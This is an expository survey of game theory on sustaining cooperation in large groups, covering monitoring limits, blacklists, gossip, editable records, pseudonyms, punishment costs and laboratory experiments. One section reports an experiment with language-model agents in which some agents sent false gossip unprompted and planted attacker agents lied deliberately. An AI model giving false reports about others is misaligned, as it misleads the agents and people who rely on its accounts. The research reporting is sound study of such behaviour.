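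One agent's action rarely decides whether a large group passes the test. With 100 players and a trigger of 14, a player's own unit makes a difference only if exactly 13 of the other 99 are missing, which happens about once in 1,100 rounds. Keeping the unit brings an immediate gain of 0.984. To outweigh that gain, future cooperation has to be worth more than 1,000, which is the value of almost 1,900 rounds. But accidents alone end cooperation about once in 2,200 rounds, which leaves almost no margin. With any trigger below 13, accidents end cooperation so early that no amount of patience is enough.

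### Patience, information and group size

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove a general theorem about this difficulty. They begin with David Hume's argument that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people can't. The two can agree, Hume says, because each knows that the whole project will be abandoned if he fails to do his part. To test Hume's claim, Sugaya and Wolitzky let patience, group size and monitoring quality vary together, whereas the usual folk theorems hold group size fixed.

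In their model, each player's action produces an individual outcome, with some error, and the players then see a public signal that depends on these outcomes. The signal's channel capacity, C, is the most information it can carry about the outcomes in one round. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit. The number of units that arrive in Game B carries at most 2.3 bits with four players and 6.7 with 100, so the maximum per player falls from about 0.58 bits to 0.07. The capacity of a market price with a fixed amount of noise stays below a fixed limit, however many firms there are. Separate ratings of every player, like those on eBay, can carry information in proportion to the number of players.

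The first theorem limits how much temptation players can resist. When all four contribute in Game B, each passes up an immediate gain of 0.6. In any equilibrium, the average gain that players pass up in this way can't exceed

constant × √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ),

where the constant depends on the range of the payoffs and the amount of noise. If (1 − δ)N/C is large, the players behave almost as they would in a single round. With a signal of fixed capacity, the average length of the game has to grow at least in proportion to the group.

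The proof first shows that a player can influence the signal only to the extent that the signal carries information about that player's outcome. When errors are independent, the information about each player adds up to at most C across all players, so average influence is limited by C/N. The companion paper, *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), links a player's influence on the signal to the strength of the incentives that patience can create. The limit holds no matter who sees the signal, even if only a mediator sees it and privately advises the players.

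The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't rule out cooperation in large groups where only a few members could gain by deviating. For example, one seller with thousands of buyers can have good reason to supply high quality if everyone sees what the seller does, because the buyers have nothing to gain by deviating.

Their second theorem shows that the limit is nearly exact. Suppose that in each round every player faces an independent chance of a public audit, which reveals that player's outcome. Patient players can then sustain cooperation if (1 − δ)N log N/C is small, which is only a factor of log N stricter than the first condition. Each player's future payoff depends mainly on their own audits. The players keep a running tally of each player's rewards and penalties over a long block of rounds and settle it by how they play in the next block. The extra log N arises because larger groups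 are more likely to include someone whose tally moves too far up or down for the next block to settle.

The requirement is far harsher for group-wide punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider equilibria where everyone's future payoffs move along a single line, so that in a symmetric game all players gain or lose together, as in a price war. Cooperation is then possible only if 1/(1 − δ) grows almost exponentially with N. This is because, as in the table above, a trigger gives each player enough reason to cooperate only if accidents almost never set it off. Punishment is then so unlikely that it must be enormous to deter anyone.

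More accurate monitoring doesn't help, because a group that can only punish everyone or no one can't use the extra detail. A group with little information therefore does better to audit a few members at random and punish those it catches than to punish everybody for a poor total. The theorem describes what happens as groups grow and gives no cut-off size, but the calculation for Game B suggests that the problem is already severe at 100 members.

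Large human cartels seem to aim their penalties at individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the Quebec federation of maple syrup producers, which has more than 7,000 members and monitors the sales of each. Violators face fines, searches, seizure of their syrup and ultimately the loss of their farms. Fear of a general price war is probably not what makes a single producer comply.

These results require that players make errors and that the errors are independent. If nobody ever erred, a public alarm that sounded whenever anyone defected could sustain cooperation in a group of any size. The first theorem also weakens if players share errors. When errors are independent only between groups of K players, KC replaces C, and when everyone shares them, the limit no longer depends on N. This matters for agents that run copies of one model, because they may make the same mistake at the same time.

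### Players who never cooperate

Forgiving strategies can withstand some accidental defections but have more trouble with a bad type, a player who always defects whatever the incentives. Ellison acknowledged that a single such player would destroy cooperation under contagion. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky asked whether any other strategy would do better. They kept the random pairs and anonymity, and assumed that each player has the same, independent probability of being a bad type.

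They conclude that cooperation disappears as the group grows, however patient the players are and whatever strategies they use. A player who can't tell partners apart can't cooperate only with those who deserve it, so cooperating is in effect a contribution to the whole group. Any rational player can also imitate a bad type by always defecting. To deter that, overall cooperation would have to fall noticeably with each additional defector. But in a large group the number of bad types is hard to predict, and one more rarely stands out. Cooperation also can't drop sharply for every additional defector, because it would soon reach zero.

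The paper's formula implies that the average payoff of rational players in Game A can't exceed three times the probability of the most likely number of bad types among the others. If 5% of players are bad types, the ceiling is 0.54 in a group of 100, 0.17 in a group of 1,000 and about 0.05 in a group of 10,000, compared with 1 when everyone cooperates. The ceiling is this low because players don't know how many bad types there are. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that patient players could sustain cooperation if they knew the exact number, even a large one, provided that cooperating were still worthwhile with that many defectors.

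Sugaya and Wolitzky also calculate how much it would help to make groups smaller. Under contagion, very patient players get the full benefit of cooperation only if their group contains no bad type. If each player has a 5% chance of being bad, this is as likely as a round without errors in the example above. If the benefits of a larger group grow in proportion to its size, the best size under contagion is about one divided by the probability of a bad type, or 20 players in this case. For the payoffs in Game A, the best size rises to about 60 under the most forgiving strategies they think could work, though they haven't proved that such strategies exist.

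If players can recognise their partners, each pair can run its own grim trigger and ignore everyone else, so a bad type spoils only their own relationships. But two particular players in a group of 100 meet only once in 99 rounds on average, so they have to be very patient. Less patient players need to learn about defectors from others. If they can learn only from how their partners act, word spreads too slowly, and cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)√N is large. If partners can also talk and pass on the names of defectors, cooperation is possible as long as (1 − δ) log N is small.

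Knowing who defected is not always enough. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that the group must also be able to hold a defector's payoff below the population average. If bad types do better than average whatever the others do, rational players gain by copying them, and in a large population almost everyone defects. In Game B, a player who keeps the unit always ends the round 1 ahead of each contributor. If everyone stops contributing, the gap falls to zero, but the defector never ends up behind.

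Their example adds money to a public goods game and lets players send payments to whomever they like. Voluntary rewards for contributors fail to sustain contributions in large populations, because a bad type who neither contributes nor pays still does better than average. Payments among the others only move money around, minus a small transaction fee. Fines that defectors can't refuse can sustain contributions, and so can rewards from a single rich outsider whom everyone knows to be reliable.

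In a second example, one player can help another at a cost to themselves, and the help also spills over to everyone else. Refusing to help a defector is an effective punishment only if the spillover to each bystander is less than half the difference between the benefit to the recipient and the cost to the helper. If helping costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, a spillover above 1 lets defectors gain too much from the help that others exchange. Below that level, patient players who see all actions can sustain cooperation among the rational members of the group.

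### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments with people also suggest that large groups struggle to cooperate when members can punish a defector only by punishing everyone. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had 142 people play repeated dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Because larger groups often also face a stronger temptation to defect, the researchers set the payoffs to keep the grim-trigger threshold the same at every size. Participants could change their action at any moment during games that lasted a minute on average. They saw what share of the group was cooperating but not who had defected.

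When participants could only cooperate or defect, average cooperation fell steadily from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate over the 21 games they played. Groups of four or more did not, and lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute of a game. Letting participants choose intermediate levels of cooperation reduced cooperation further, although one might have expected it to help a group build trust in small steps.

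Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the effect of group size to players' uncertainty about what the others will do. If each of the others follows grim trigger with probability p, cooperation survives the first round with probability p^(N−1). At p = 0.5, that probability is 1/2 for a pair and 1/256 for a group of nine. With Game A's values of G and L, the δ at which cooperation becomes worth the risk rises from 0.5 for two players to 0.8 for four and 0.992 for nine.

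In the original analysis, δ was calculated as the chance that the game would continue for another tenth of a second, and by that measure cooperation was worth the risk even in groups of nine. People don't react that fast. If they need a full second, δ is about 0.983, which is too low for cooperation to be worth the risk for nine players under any of the payoffs in the experiment. So the explanation could still be right, but that depends on how quickly people respond.

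The experiment had no artificial errors and gave nobody a way to single out a defector, so it can't test the prediction that targeted punishment works better in large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky list that prediction as a question for future experiments.

Size alone doesn't always reduce cooperation. In one of the earlier experiments that Martínez-Martínez and Normann review, Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues (2015) compared public goods games with four and eight players. The larger groups contributed less when each contributed unit returned a lot to every member, but more when it returned little. In these games the return to each member stays fixed as the group grows, so a contribution does more total good in a larger group. Johannes Diederich and colleagues (2016) also found that contributions rose with size in groups of 10, 40 and 100.

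## Gossip, records and punishment aimed at the defector

Group-wide punishment works badly in large groups, especially when a few members always defect. Members can instead refuse to cooperate with the defector and keep cooperating with everyone else. To do that, they have to recognise the members they meet and find out how those members have treated others.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, studied whether players can find this out without talking. In their model, N players meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma such as Game A. Players recognise and remember their partners but don't see what happens in other pairs. Each player has a small, independent probability ε of being a bad type. We set ε at 5% in the examples below.

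Suppose δ is 0.999 and N is 10,000. The game lasts 1,000 rounds on average, but two given players meet only once in about 10,000 rounds. Their future meetings are worth a total of about 0.1 to each of them, so a grim trigger between the two can't deter a defection that gains 0.5 today. The same threat would be enough in a population of up to about 2,000. In a larger one, a player has reason to cooperate only if third parties will also punish a defection.

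### One bit per action

Players who can't talk can still inform third parties by the way they act. But an action in Game A is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit of information. A player who wants to treat each of N others as they deserve needs on the order of N bits about them, and collecting those takes on the order of N rounds. By then the punishment is too distant to deter anyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that as (1 − δ)N grows without limit, average payoffs in every equilibrium approach 0, the payoff from universal defection. (An earlier statement of the theorem required (1 − δ)√N to be large, which takes a much bigger population.)

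The proof limits how far one player's type can affect what another player sees. In a majority vote among N people, each voter changes the result with a probability of about 1/√N, so their influence adds up to about √N. If the voters split into k equal groups that each hold their own vote, the total rises to about √(kN). Sugaya and Wolitzky show that, apart from a constant that depends on ε, no other signal of k bits gives the voters more influence. After t rounds, a player has seen about 2t bits, namely their own actions and their partners'. Averaged over the whole game, with later rounds discounted, one player's influence on another's history is therefore at most about

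√( 2/(ε(1 − δ)N) ).

When this number is close to zero, a player can defect all the time and the others will treat her almost as if she had cooperated.

The theorem shows that silent punishment eventually fails as the population grows, but it doesn't establish whether it already fails at 10,000 players. With 10,000 players and δ = 0.999, (1 − δ)N is 10 and its bound on influence is 2, which rules nothing out because influence can't exceed 1. For Game A, the inequality in the proof rules out full cooperation only above about 325,000 players.

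### Blacklists

When partners can talk before they act, Sugaya and Wolitzky's simplest strategy has each player keep a blacklist that starts empty. Partners exchange lists when they meet, and each adds the names on the other's list to their own. Rational players cooperate with anyone who isn't on their list and defect against anyone who is. If a partner defects against them, they add that partner to the list.

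News of a defection spreads as fast as contagion. In a population of 10,000, a little over half know 13 rounds after the defection, and almost all know after 16. Someone who defects against everyone she meets could cheat about 14 partners in that time, earning about 20 points but giving up cooperation worth about 950.

In this case, cooperation is provably possible when (1 − δ) log N is small enough. In the example, this quantity is about 0.009, using natural logarithms. The condition is nearly the best possible, because at most 2^t players can have heard of a defection after t rounds. If (1 − δ) log N is very large, news of a defection spreads too slowly to deter anyone, whatever the players tell each other.

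Unlike contagion, gossip identifies the defector, but this requires long messages. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when partners rarely meet again, the number of possible messages must grow exponentially with N. This means players must be able to pass on, in one conversation, a good-or-bad verdict on each member of a sizeable share of the population. Software can do this easily, since verdicts on 10,000 players take up 1.25 kilobytes.

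### From an approximate equilibrium to an exact one

The blacklist strategy is only an approximate equilibrium. Players can gain by deviating from it, but the gain shrinks towards zero as the theorem's condition becomes easier to meet.

A player who punishes a blacklisted partner by defecting ends up on that partner's blacklist. The players can easily avoid this by listing only those who defect against someone who cooperates in the same round.

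The other flaw is harder to fix. By bad luck, a player might meet or hear about so many defectors that she comes to believe only one other rational player is left. She would meet that player once in 9,999 rounds on average, and a payoff that far in the future is worth 0.00005 of a payoff today. She should therefore defect against him even though he is on nobody's list. Telling players to defect once they know that few rational players remain doesn't solve the problem. Each player would have to guess how many rational players the others believe remain, and what the others believe about one another's beliefs, so cooperation could break down even when most players are rational.

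Sugaya and Wolitzky fix this with a much more complex strategy. All rational players cooperate in the first round, which separates them from the bad types. The rest of the game is divided into long blocks, and at the start of each one everyone defects while they pass on what they know, until they agree on who cooperated in the first round. If too few did, everyone defects for the whole block. The other players don't punish someone who defects because the news about the first round didn't reach her, since they can later establish that she hadn't heard it.

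Players also name everyone who passed on each piece of news. Listeners judge a player's conduct only by reports that did not pass through that player. Both partners witness each meeting, so no single player can falsify the record of it. Player 1 then decides whether player 2 deserves good or bad treatment in the next block, player 2 decides for player 3, and so on. A player's verdict does not affect their own payoff, so nobody gains by giving a false one.

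This makes the equilibrium exact under the same condition on (1 − δ) log N. Sugaya and Wolitzky warn against reading it as a description of real behaviour, and they leave open whether a simpler strategy would work. The bad types in their model can't cooperate, but they are selfish rather than malicious, and use talk only to get others to cooperate with them. Later work would have to address what happens when some players spread false reports on purpose.

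### Witnesses and routes

Sugaya and Wolitzky trace the idea of separating reporters' payoffs from their reports to Kandori and Matsushima's 1998 folk theorem for private monitoring and to work Olivier Compte published the same year. Suppose each of the four players in Game B gets a private, noisy reading of what every other player contributed. Players 2, 3 and 4 report their readings of player 1, and the group uses the reports to decide how well player 1 does in later rounds. If this doesn't change the reporters' own payoffs, they do as well by being honest as by lying. But they also gain nothing from honesty, so a small loss from reporting, or a small bribe, could be enough to silence them.

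Witnesses can also check one another. Elchanan Ben-Porath and Michael Kahneman showed in 1996 that a folk theorem holds if players can make public announcements and at least two others observe each player. If only one witness lies, another witness's report will contradict the lie.

On a network where players see only their neighbours' moves, a player who is the only link between one part of the network and the rest can suppress reports of their own defections. Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala found in 1998 that, for players who don't discount the future, a folk theorem holds for every choice of payoffs if and only if the network stays connected after any one player is removed.

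### Why a victim may keep quiet

A victim may do better by hiding a defection than by reporting it. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows this with three players, Ann, Bob and Carol, who meet in pairs at random times. At each meeting, both players choose an effort level a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises their partner's by a + a². If both choose the same a, each gains a overall. More effort is better for both, but it also increases what a player gains by shirking.

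Suppose the players are just patient enough that a partner's future cooperation at effort a is worth a today. If each pair relies only on its own grim trigger, shirking saves a² and loses a, so the highest effort a pair can sustain is 1. If a shirker always lost both partners, the highest effort would be 2. But Ann might shirk on Bob and then reach Carol before Bob does, which lowers the limit to 1.25.

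Suppose everyone works at an effort of 1.25, Ann shirks on Bob, and Bob next meets Carol. If Bob tells Carol, both will shun Ann for good. Each then has only the other's cooperation to lose, so they can trust each other only up to an effort of 1, and Bob gets 1 today and 1 in future value, for a total of 2. If he says nothing, Carol works at 1.25 and he can shirk on her, which gives him 1.25 + 1.25² = 2.81, more than he gets by telling her, even though he loses her cooperation afterwards.

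Bob has the same reason to keep quiet at any effort above 1. Permanent ostracism therefore achieves no more than separate grim triggers. Ali and Miller prove this for any number of players, even though players in their model can only hide evidence, not forge it.

Forgiveness restores the motive to report. If Ann will eventually return, Bob has more to lose by cheating Carol, because he might still be ostracized when Ann comes back and so lose her cooperation as well as Carol's. With the patience assumed here, the theorem guarantees that temporary ostracism beats permanent ostracism in groups of four or more. In Ali and Miller's construction, each defector returns at their own random time. Temporary ostracism would bring no improvement if all defectors returned at once.

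Sugaya and Wolitzky, by contrast, find that the need for honest reports doesn't limit cooperation when players are extremely patient. Ali and Miller hold patience fixed and ask how much effort it can support. Both papers face the difficulty that a player who knows nearly everyone else has defected has little left to lose.

*Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2022) shows how trade can avoid this problem. In its model, buyers and sellers meet repeatedly and also exchange news with others on their own side of the market. If payment and delivery happen at the same moment, both sides are tempted to cheat, and permanent ostracism again does no better than separate grim triggers. If the buyer pays first, only the seller is tempted, because the seller can withhold the goods from a buyer who pays too little. Buyers then lose nothing by reporting a cheat, and the market can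 support as much trade as it would if everyone had to tell the truth. The same is true if an outside enforcer guarantees one side's performance.

### Records that players edit themselves

Reputation systems often let those being rated influence their own records, for example when a restaurant pays a customer to take down a bad review. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) studies a very large population in which players can erase the latest entry in their own records. New partners see the remaining entries but not how many games the player has played.

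A player who erases an entry keeps the record she had, so defecting never makes her prospects worse. The only way to motivate cooperation is then to reward it with a good entry that brings better treatment later. In Game A, each act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 0.5, and her prospects have to rise to make up for it. They can't keep rising, because her average payoff per round always lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

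Suppose players have a 0.1% chance of leaving after each round, so they stay for 1,000 rounds on average. Suppose impatience also makes them discount each later round by 10%. Under Pei's formula, a player can then cooperate in at most about 36 of those 1,000 rounds. With perfect monitoring, the same players could cooperate in every round, because their discount factor δ, which combines impatience with the chance of leaving, is about 0.9. If players stay even longer without becoming more patient, the share of rounds in which they cooperate falls towards zero.

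Players who stay for a moderate time can sustain some cooperation if cooperating lowers their payoff less against a defector than against a cooperator. In Pei's example, newcomers cooperate with veterans. Players become veterans after cooperating once, and then defect against everybody. If players stayed very long, there would be so many veterans that becoming one would no longer be worthwhile. In Game A, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 whatever the partner does. Pei shows that in such games, however long players stay, nobody cooperates in any equilibrium that survives slight private uncertainty about payoffs.

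These results depend on partners not knowing how many games a player has played. If they knew, they could tell when an entry was missing from the record, and the theorem would no longer apply. Ali and Miller reach a similar conclusion about gossip. If everyone can see when two players met, and the players can prove what happened, silence about a meeting looks like an admission, and permanent ostracism works after all. A public count of dealings may therefore be more useful than another channel for complaints.

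### New names

A blacklist is no use against a defector who can return under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Pei notes that players in their model can erase their entire record but can't edit single entries.

Suppose established players in Game A cooperate and get 1 a round. A player who defects gains 0.5 today and starts the next round as a newcomer. She is deterred only if newcomers expect to get at least 0.5/δ less in total than established players. The group can't tell a returning cheat from an honest beginner, so it has to impose this loss on every newcomer, even if nobody ever cheats. A newcomer loses 1 if the first round is mutual defection, which is enough if δ is at least 0.5.

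Friedman and Resnick found that no equilibrium does substantially better than putting this burden on newcomers. They considered two alternatives, entry fees and identifiers that a trusted body issues only once to each person. Such an identifier can hide its owner's identity, as long as the owner can't replace it.

Fleischmann and colleagues propose that new partnerships begin with deliberately poor rounds, which also discourage agents from defecting and then starting over with a new partner. If names last and gossip is honest, a group can trust newcomers from the first round, as players do in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, where blacklists start empty.

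Players without visible names can create their own. Ali and Miller describe a scheme by Joyee Deb in which anonymous players give one another signatures in conversation. Because an impostor might use someone else's signature, the scheme punishes the defector's whole community.

### Gossip among language-model agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether language models can sustain cooperation through gossip alone. In each of 36 rounds, two of nine agents met, and one of them, the donor, could give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other 5. No pair met twice, so a recipient could never repay or punish the donor directly. Agents alternated roles between meetings, and each made only four decisions as a donor. The prompt described the agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational.

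After each meeting, the recipient sent the whole group a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The recipient had no opportunity to cheat in that meeting and would never meet the donor again, so it had no obvious reason to lie.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium here if δ is at least 0.2, the ratio of cost to benefit. But under the strategy in the proof by Zhu and colleagues, a donor who refuses to help a known defector is truthfully reported as having defected, and so would do better to help. Sugaya and Wolitzky fixed the same flaw in their own strategy. The flaw disappears if only refusals to help recipients in good standing count as defection.

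The table shows donors' cooperation rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. In the first two columns, the prompt described the game as continuing indefinitely and set δ at 0.99. In the last column, agents knew which round was the final one.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 | 0 |
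| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models, and in six of them the effect nearly disappeared when agents knew when the game would end, as the theory predicts. The averages for Kimi, Qwen and Gemini are imprecise, with standard errors of 16 to 24 points.

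Zhu and colleagues also lowered δ to 0.1, at which cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. DeepSeek stopped cooperating entirely in its reasoning mode but still cooperated 27% of the time in its chat mode. o4-mini cooperated 1% of the time, Kimi and Gemini about half the time, and GPT-4o mini every time. Some of these models responded to the value of a reputation, while GPT-4o mini cooperated whenever there was gossip, whether or not cooperating benefited it.

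Donors learned from the prompt that the recipient would publish a permanent message about them, and that later agents might act on such messages. The experiment therefore shows that models can use a reputation system after someone has explained it to them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation had only a weak effect.

In a second game, both partners decided at the same time whether to pay 1 to give the other 5, so each could cheat the other. On the scale of Game A, G and L are both 0.25. With gossip, DeepSeek in reasoning mode still cooperated every time, and o4-mini 95% of the time. But DeepSeek in chat mode cooperated only 68% of the time, Qwen 49%, Gemini 23% and Llama 17%. Ali and Miller's work on markets suggests that gossip should work less well when both sides can cheat. However, this game also had fewer agents and rounds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

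When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents which number meant good conduct. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

Some agents published false reports without being told to. One Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just defected, and one Qwen agent accused a donor of defecting when the donor had given. To test deliberate lies, Zhu and colleagues added two attackers who always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping the attackers. But in a group of this size, a message reaches everyone at once and agents soon meet many of the others themselves. In a population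 of 10,000, an agent would have to judge almost every accusation without having met the accused.

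## Who bears the cost of punishing

Once a group knows who defected, someone still has to punish the defector. In Game A, a player punishes a partner by defecting, which raises her own payoff that round by 0.5. In Game B, a contribution benefits all four players, so the others can't withhold it from the defector alone. To single out a defector, they need an additional measure such as a fine, and fining someone usually takes money, effort or risk.

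If a fine keeps people contributing, everyone gains, no matter who paid to impose it. Each member would therefore rather leave the punishing to others. Economists call this second-order free-riding, while first-order free-riding is failing to contribute. In 1986 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi described a system of sanctions as itself a public good.

### Fines in Game B

Suppose that after each round of Game B, players see who contributed, and any of them can pay 0.2 to fine another player 0.6. Many experiments use this ratio of one to three. If the players meet only once, the fine comes too late to change anyone's contribution, so a player who cares only about her own payoff keeps her 0.2. The others foresee this, so the threat deters nobody and all four keep their units. A known last round has the same effect on a repeated game. Nobody would pay to fine anyone in that round, so nobody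 contributes in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

When the game has no known last round, the group can name a punisher. Player 1 fines any other player who defects, and player 2 fines player 1 if player 1 defects. The fine is slightly more than 0.6. If the punisher fails to fine a defector, everyone permanently stops contributing.

A defector now gains 0.6 and loses slightly more in the same round, so the fine deters at any δ, provided the defector expects it. The punisher saves 0.2 by doing nothing but loses 0.6 in every later round. She complies if

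0.2 ≤ 0.6 × δ/(1 − δ),

that is, if δ is at least 0.25. Grim trigger needs 0.5. The difference arises because the threat of collapse only has to make one player pay 0.2, whereas under grim trigger it has to make every player pass up 0.6.

Fines also limit the damage from accidents. If each player accidentally fails to contribute 5% of the time and a single failure ends cooperation, a group of four cooperates for about five rounds. With fines, play continues after an accident, and each accident destroys 0.8 (the fine plus the punisher's payment). These losses take about 0.04 a round from each player's average payoff of 0.57.

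The arrangement fails, however, if one player is a bad type who defects and takes the fine in every round. The three contributors then get 0.2 each, but the one who punishes spends all of hers on imposing the fine and is left with 0. She would also get 0 if cooperation ended, so she has no reason to continue, however patient she is. The defector still gets about 0.6 a round, three times as much as each of the other two contributors. Meeting Sugaya and Wolitzky's condition, that a group must be able to hold a defector's payoff below the average, would require a much larger fine.

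The table compares this arrangement with grim trigger and with two others that spread the duty differently.

| Arrangement in Game B | Lowest δ | If a punisher fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, no fines | 0.5 | Does not arise |
| One punisher | 0.25 | Cooperation ends |
| Three punishers who split the cost | 0.1 | Cooperation ends |
| One punisher, whom another player fines if she fails | 0.33 | She loses 0.6 in the next round |

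### Punishing those who do not punish

Robert Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) simulated populations of 20 agents that differed in how readily they defected and how readily they punished. Agents with high payoffs left more copies of themselves. When agents could punish only defectors, readiness to punish tended to die out, because punishing lowered the punisher's own payoff, and defection returned. Axelrod then let agents also punish anyone who saw a defection and ignored it, a rule he called a metanorm. A norm against defection took hold in all five runs. But José Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in 2005 and found that the norm often collapsed in much longer runs or after small changes to the assumptions.

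In a repeated game, one rule can cover players who fail to punish, players who fail to punish them, and so on without end. Suppose a player in Game B who fails to punish is fined 0.6 in the next round, and another player must pay 0.2 to impose the fine or be fined under the same rule. Failing to punish saves 0.2 now and loses 0.6 in the next round, so each player complies if δ is at least 1/3. This requires more patience than the threat of collapse does, because the punisher has less to lose, but one lapse no longer ends cooperation for everybody. The group must be able to see who failed to punish as well as who failed to contribute.

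### Acting together and paying in advance

A lone punisher bears the whole cost and may achieve little. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles (2010) modelled people who signal, at a small cost, that they are willing to punish, and then punish only if enough others have signalled too. The total cost of punishing a defector falls as more people take part. When these conditional punishers are rare, they bear only the cost of signalling, so the trait can spread. Rare unconditional punishers bear the cost of punishing every defector they meet, and they disappear.

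Splitting the cost helps in Game B even if the total stays at 0.2. Each of the three innocent players then bears 0.067, and each complies if δ is at least 0.1, provided that cooperation ends when any of them fails to bear its share. With a bad type in the group, each still stands to lose about 0.13 a round if cooperation ends. But if the rule requires only two of the three to punish, the earlier problem returns, because each would prefer to be the one who stays out.

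Lucas Molleman, Felix Kölle, Chris Starmer and Simon Gächter reported in 2019 that the most common preference in their experiments was to punish a peer only if somebody else did too.

Groups can also fund enforcement before they know whether anyone will defect. Karl Sigmund, Hannelore De Silva and colleagues (2010) compared punishment by individual peers with a common pool that members fund before they contribute to the public good. Members who don't fund the pool are visible in every round, while those who leave peer punishment to others are hard to spot when everybody contributes, because there is nobody to punish. In their model, the pool won out when the group could also punish members who left enforcement to others, and individual punishers did better when it couldn't.

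The pool's disadvantage is that members contribute even when nobody defects. If the four players in Game B together set aside 0.2 each round, each gets 0.55 instead of 0.6. With accidental defections 5% of the time, individual punishers would give up only 0.01 per player per round.

### Enforcers who depend on the community

The designated punisher in Game B resembles the enforcer, or police officer, in a model from *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018). The basic version has k producers and one enforcer. A producer who works at level x bears a cost of x and gives f(x) to everyone else, including the enforcer. The enforcer can spend y to lower a producer's payoff by g(y).

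Acemoglu and Wolitzky look for the equilibrium with the most cooperation. When enforcement is effective enough, the enforcer in that equilibrium punishes a shirker once, as harshly as she is willing to, and everyone returns to work in the next round. If she fails to punish, all producers stop working for good. Two equations determine the highest sustainable levels of work and punishment:

x = g(y) and y = δ/(1 − δ) × k f(x).

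A producer who shirks saves x but loses g(y). If the enforcer does not punish shirking, it saves y but loses the benefit of k producers' work in every later round.

The producers don't also withdraw cooperation from the defector because that would hurt the enforcer too, and her only reason to punish is the cooperation she expects afterwards. With the numbers from Game B, if one producer withholds a unit in the round after a defection, the defector and the enforcer each lose 0.4δ. The most that the group can ask the enforcer to spend then falls by 0.4δ. Each unit she spends takes three from the defector, so the largest possible fine falls by 1.2δ. The defector's total penalty is therefore 0.8δ smaller than if no producer had withheld.

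The same holds whenever each unit the enforcer spends takes at least one unit from the defector. This matters when the enforcer is already doing as much as she is willing to, as in an equilibrium that gets the most cooperation from everyone. In Game B with a δ well above 0.25, she would be willing to do more, so withdrawing cooperation is merely unnecessary.

Punishing one offence repeatedly doesn't help either. If the enforcer is going to punish a producer again in the next round, the producer has less reason to go back to work. And spreading each penalty over several rounds would reduce the total punishment for someone who shirks in every round.

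If punishing harms the enforcer more than the defector, then in the best equilibrium the enforcer punishes and the other producers also reduce their work for one round, while the defector works as before. If producers can exclude one person from the benefits of cooperation, they ostracise the defector instead. An enforcer who doesn't produce is worth having if the players are patient, the group is large or punishment is effective. Otherwise, the group may do better with one more producer and grim trigger.

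Acemoglu and Wolitzky also point out that cooperation under an enforcer collapses only after two errors, one by a producer and one by the enforcer. If the punisher in Game B also fails by accident 5% of the time, cooperation lasts roughly 100 rounds instead of five.

The model assumes that some people only produce and others only punish. Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect the best equilibria to be more complicated when everyone can do both, as in Game B. Their claim that pure enforcement is best therefore doesn't apply to Game B, although the calculation of the punisher's patience does. The claim can also fail when producers know things that the enforcers don't, but in their example, a scheme that exploits this difference raises the highest level of work only from 493.827 to 493.830.

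In the model, enforcers can misbehave only by punishing too little. If they could also rob producers, the threat that cooperation will collapse would deter robbery just as well, as long as everyone could see it. The model also allows for a hierarchy in which each level of enforcers punishes the one below, and the community disciplines only the top level. To do so, the whole community must be willing to stop cooperating, even though all its members would gain by agreeing to forgive the enforcer.

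### People who pay to punish

Experiments with people contradict the prediction that nobody will pay to fine another player. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play a version of Game B for ten rounds with fines and ten without. Each player had 20 tokens a round.

In the rounds with fines, players saw each other's contributions and could assign points to one another. Each point removed 10% of the target's income for that round. A player's first point to someone cost one token, and further points cost more. If three players contributed everything and one contributed nothing, a single point from each of the three made defection unprofitable. The three points cut the defector's income from 44 tokens to 30.8, and contributing would have earned 32.

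Everybody knew which round was last, so selfish players should have contributed nothing and fined nobody. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

| | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| New groups each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

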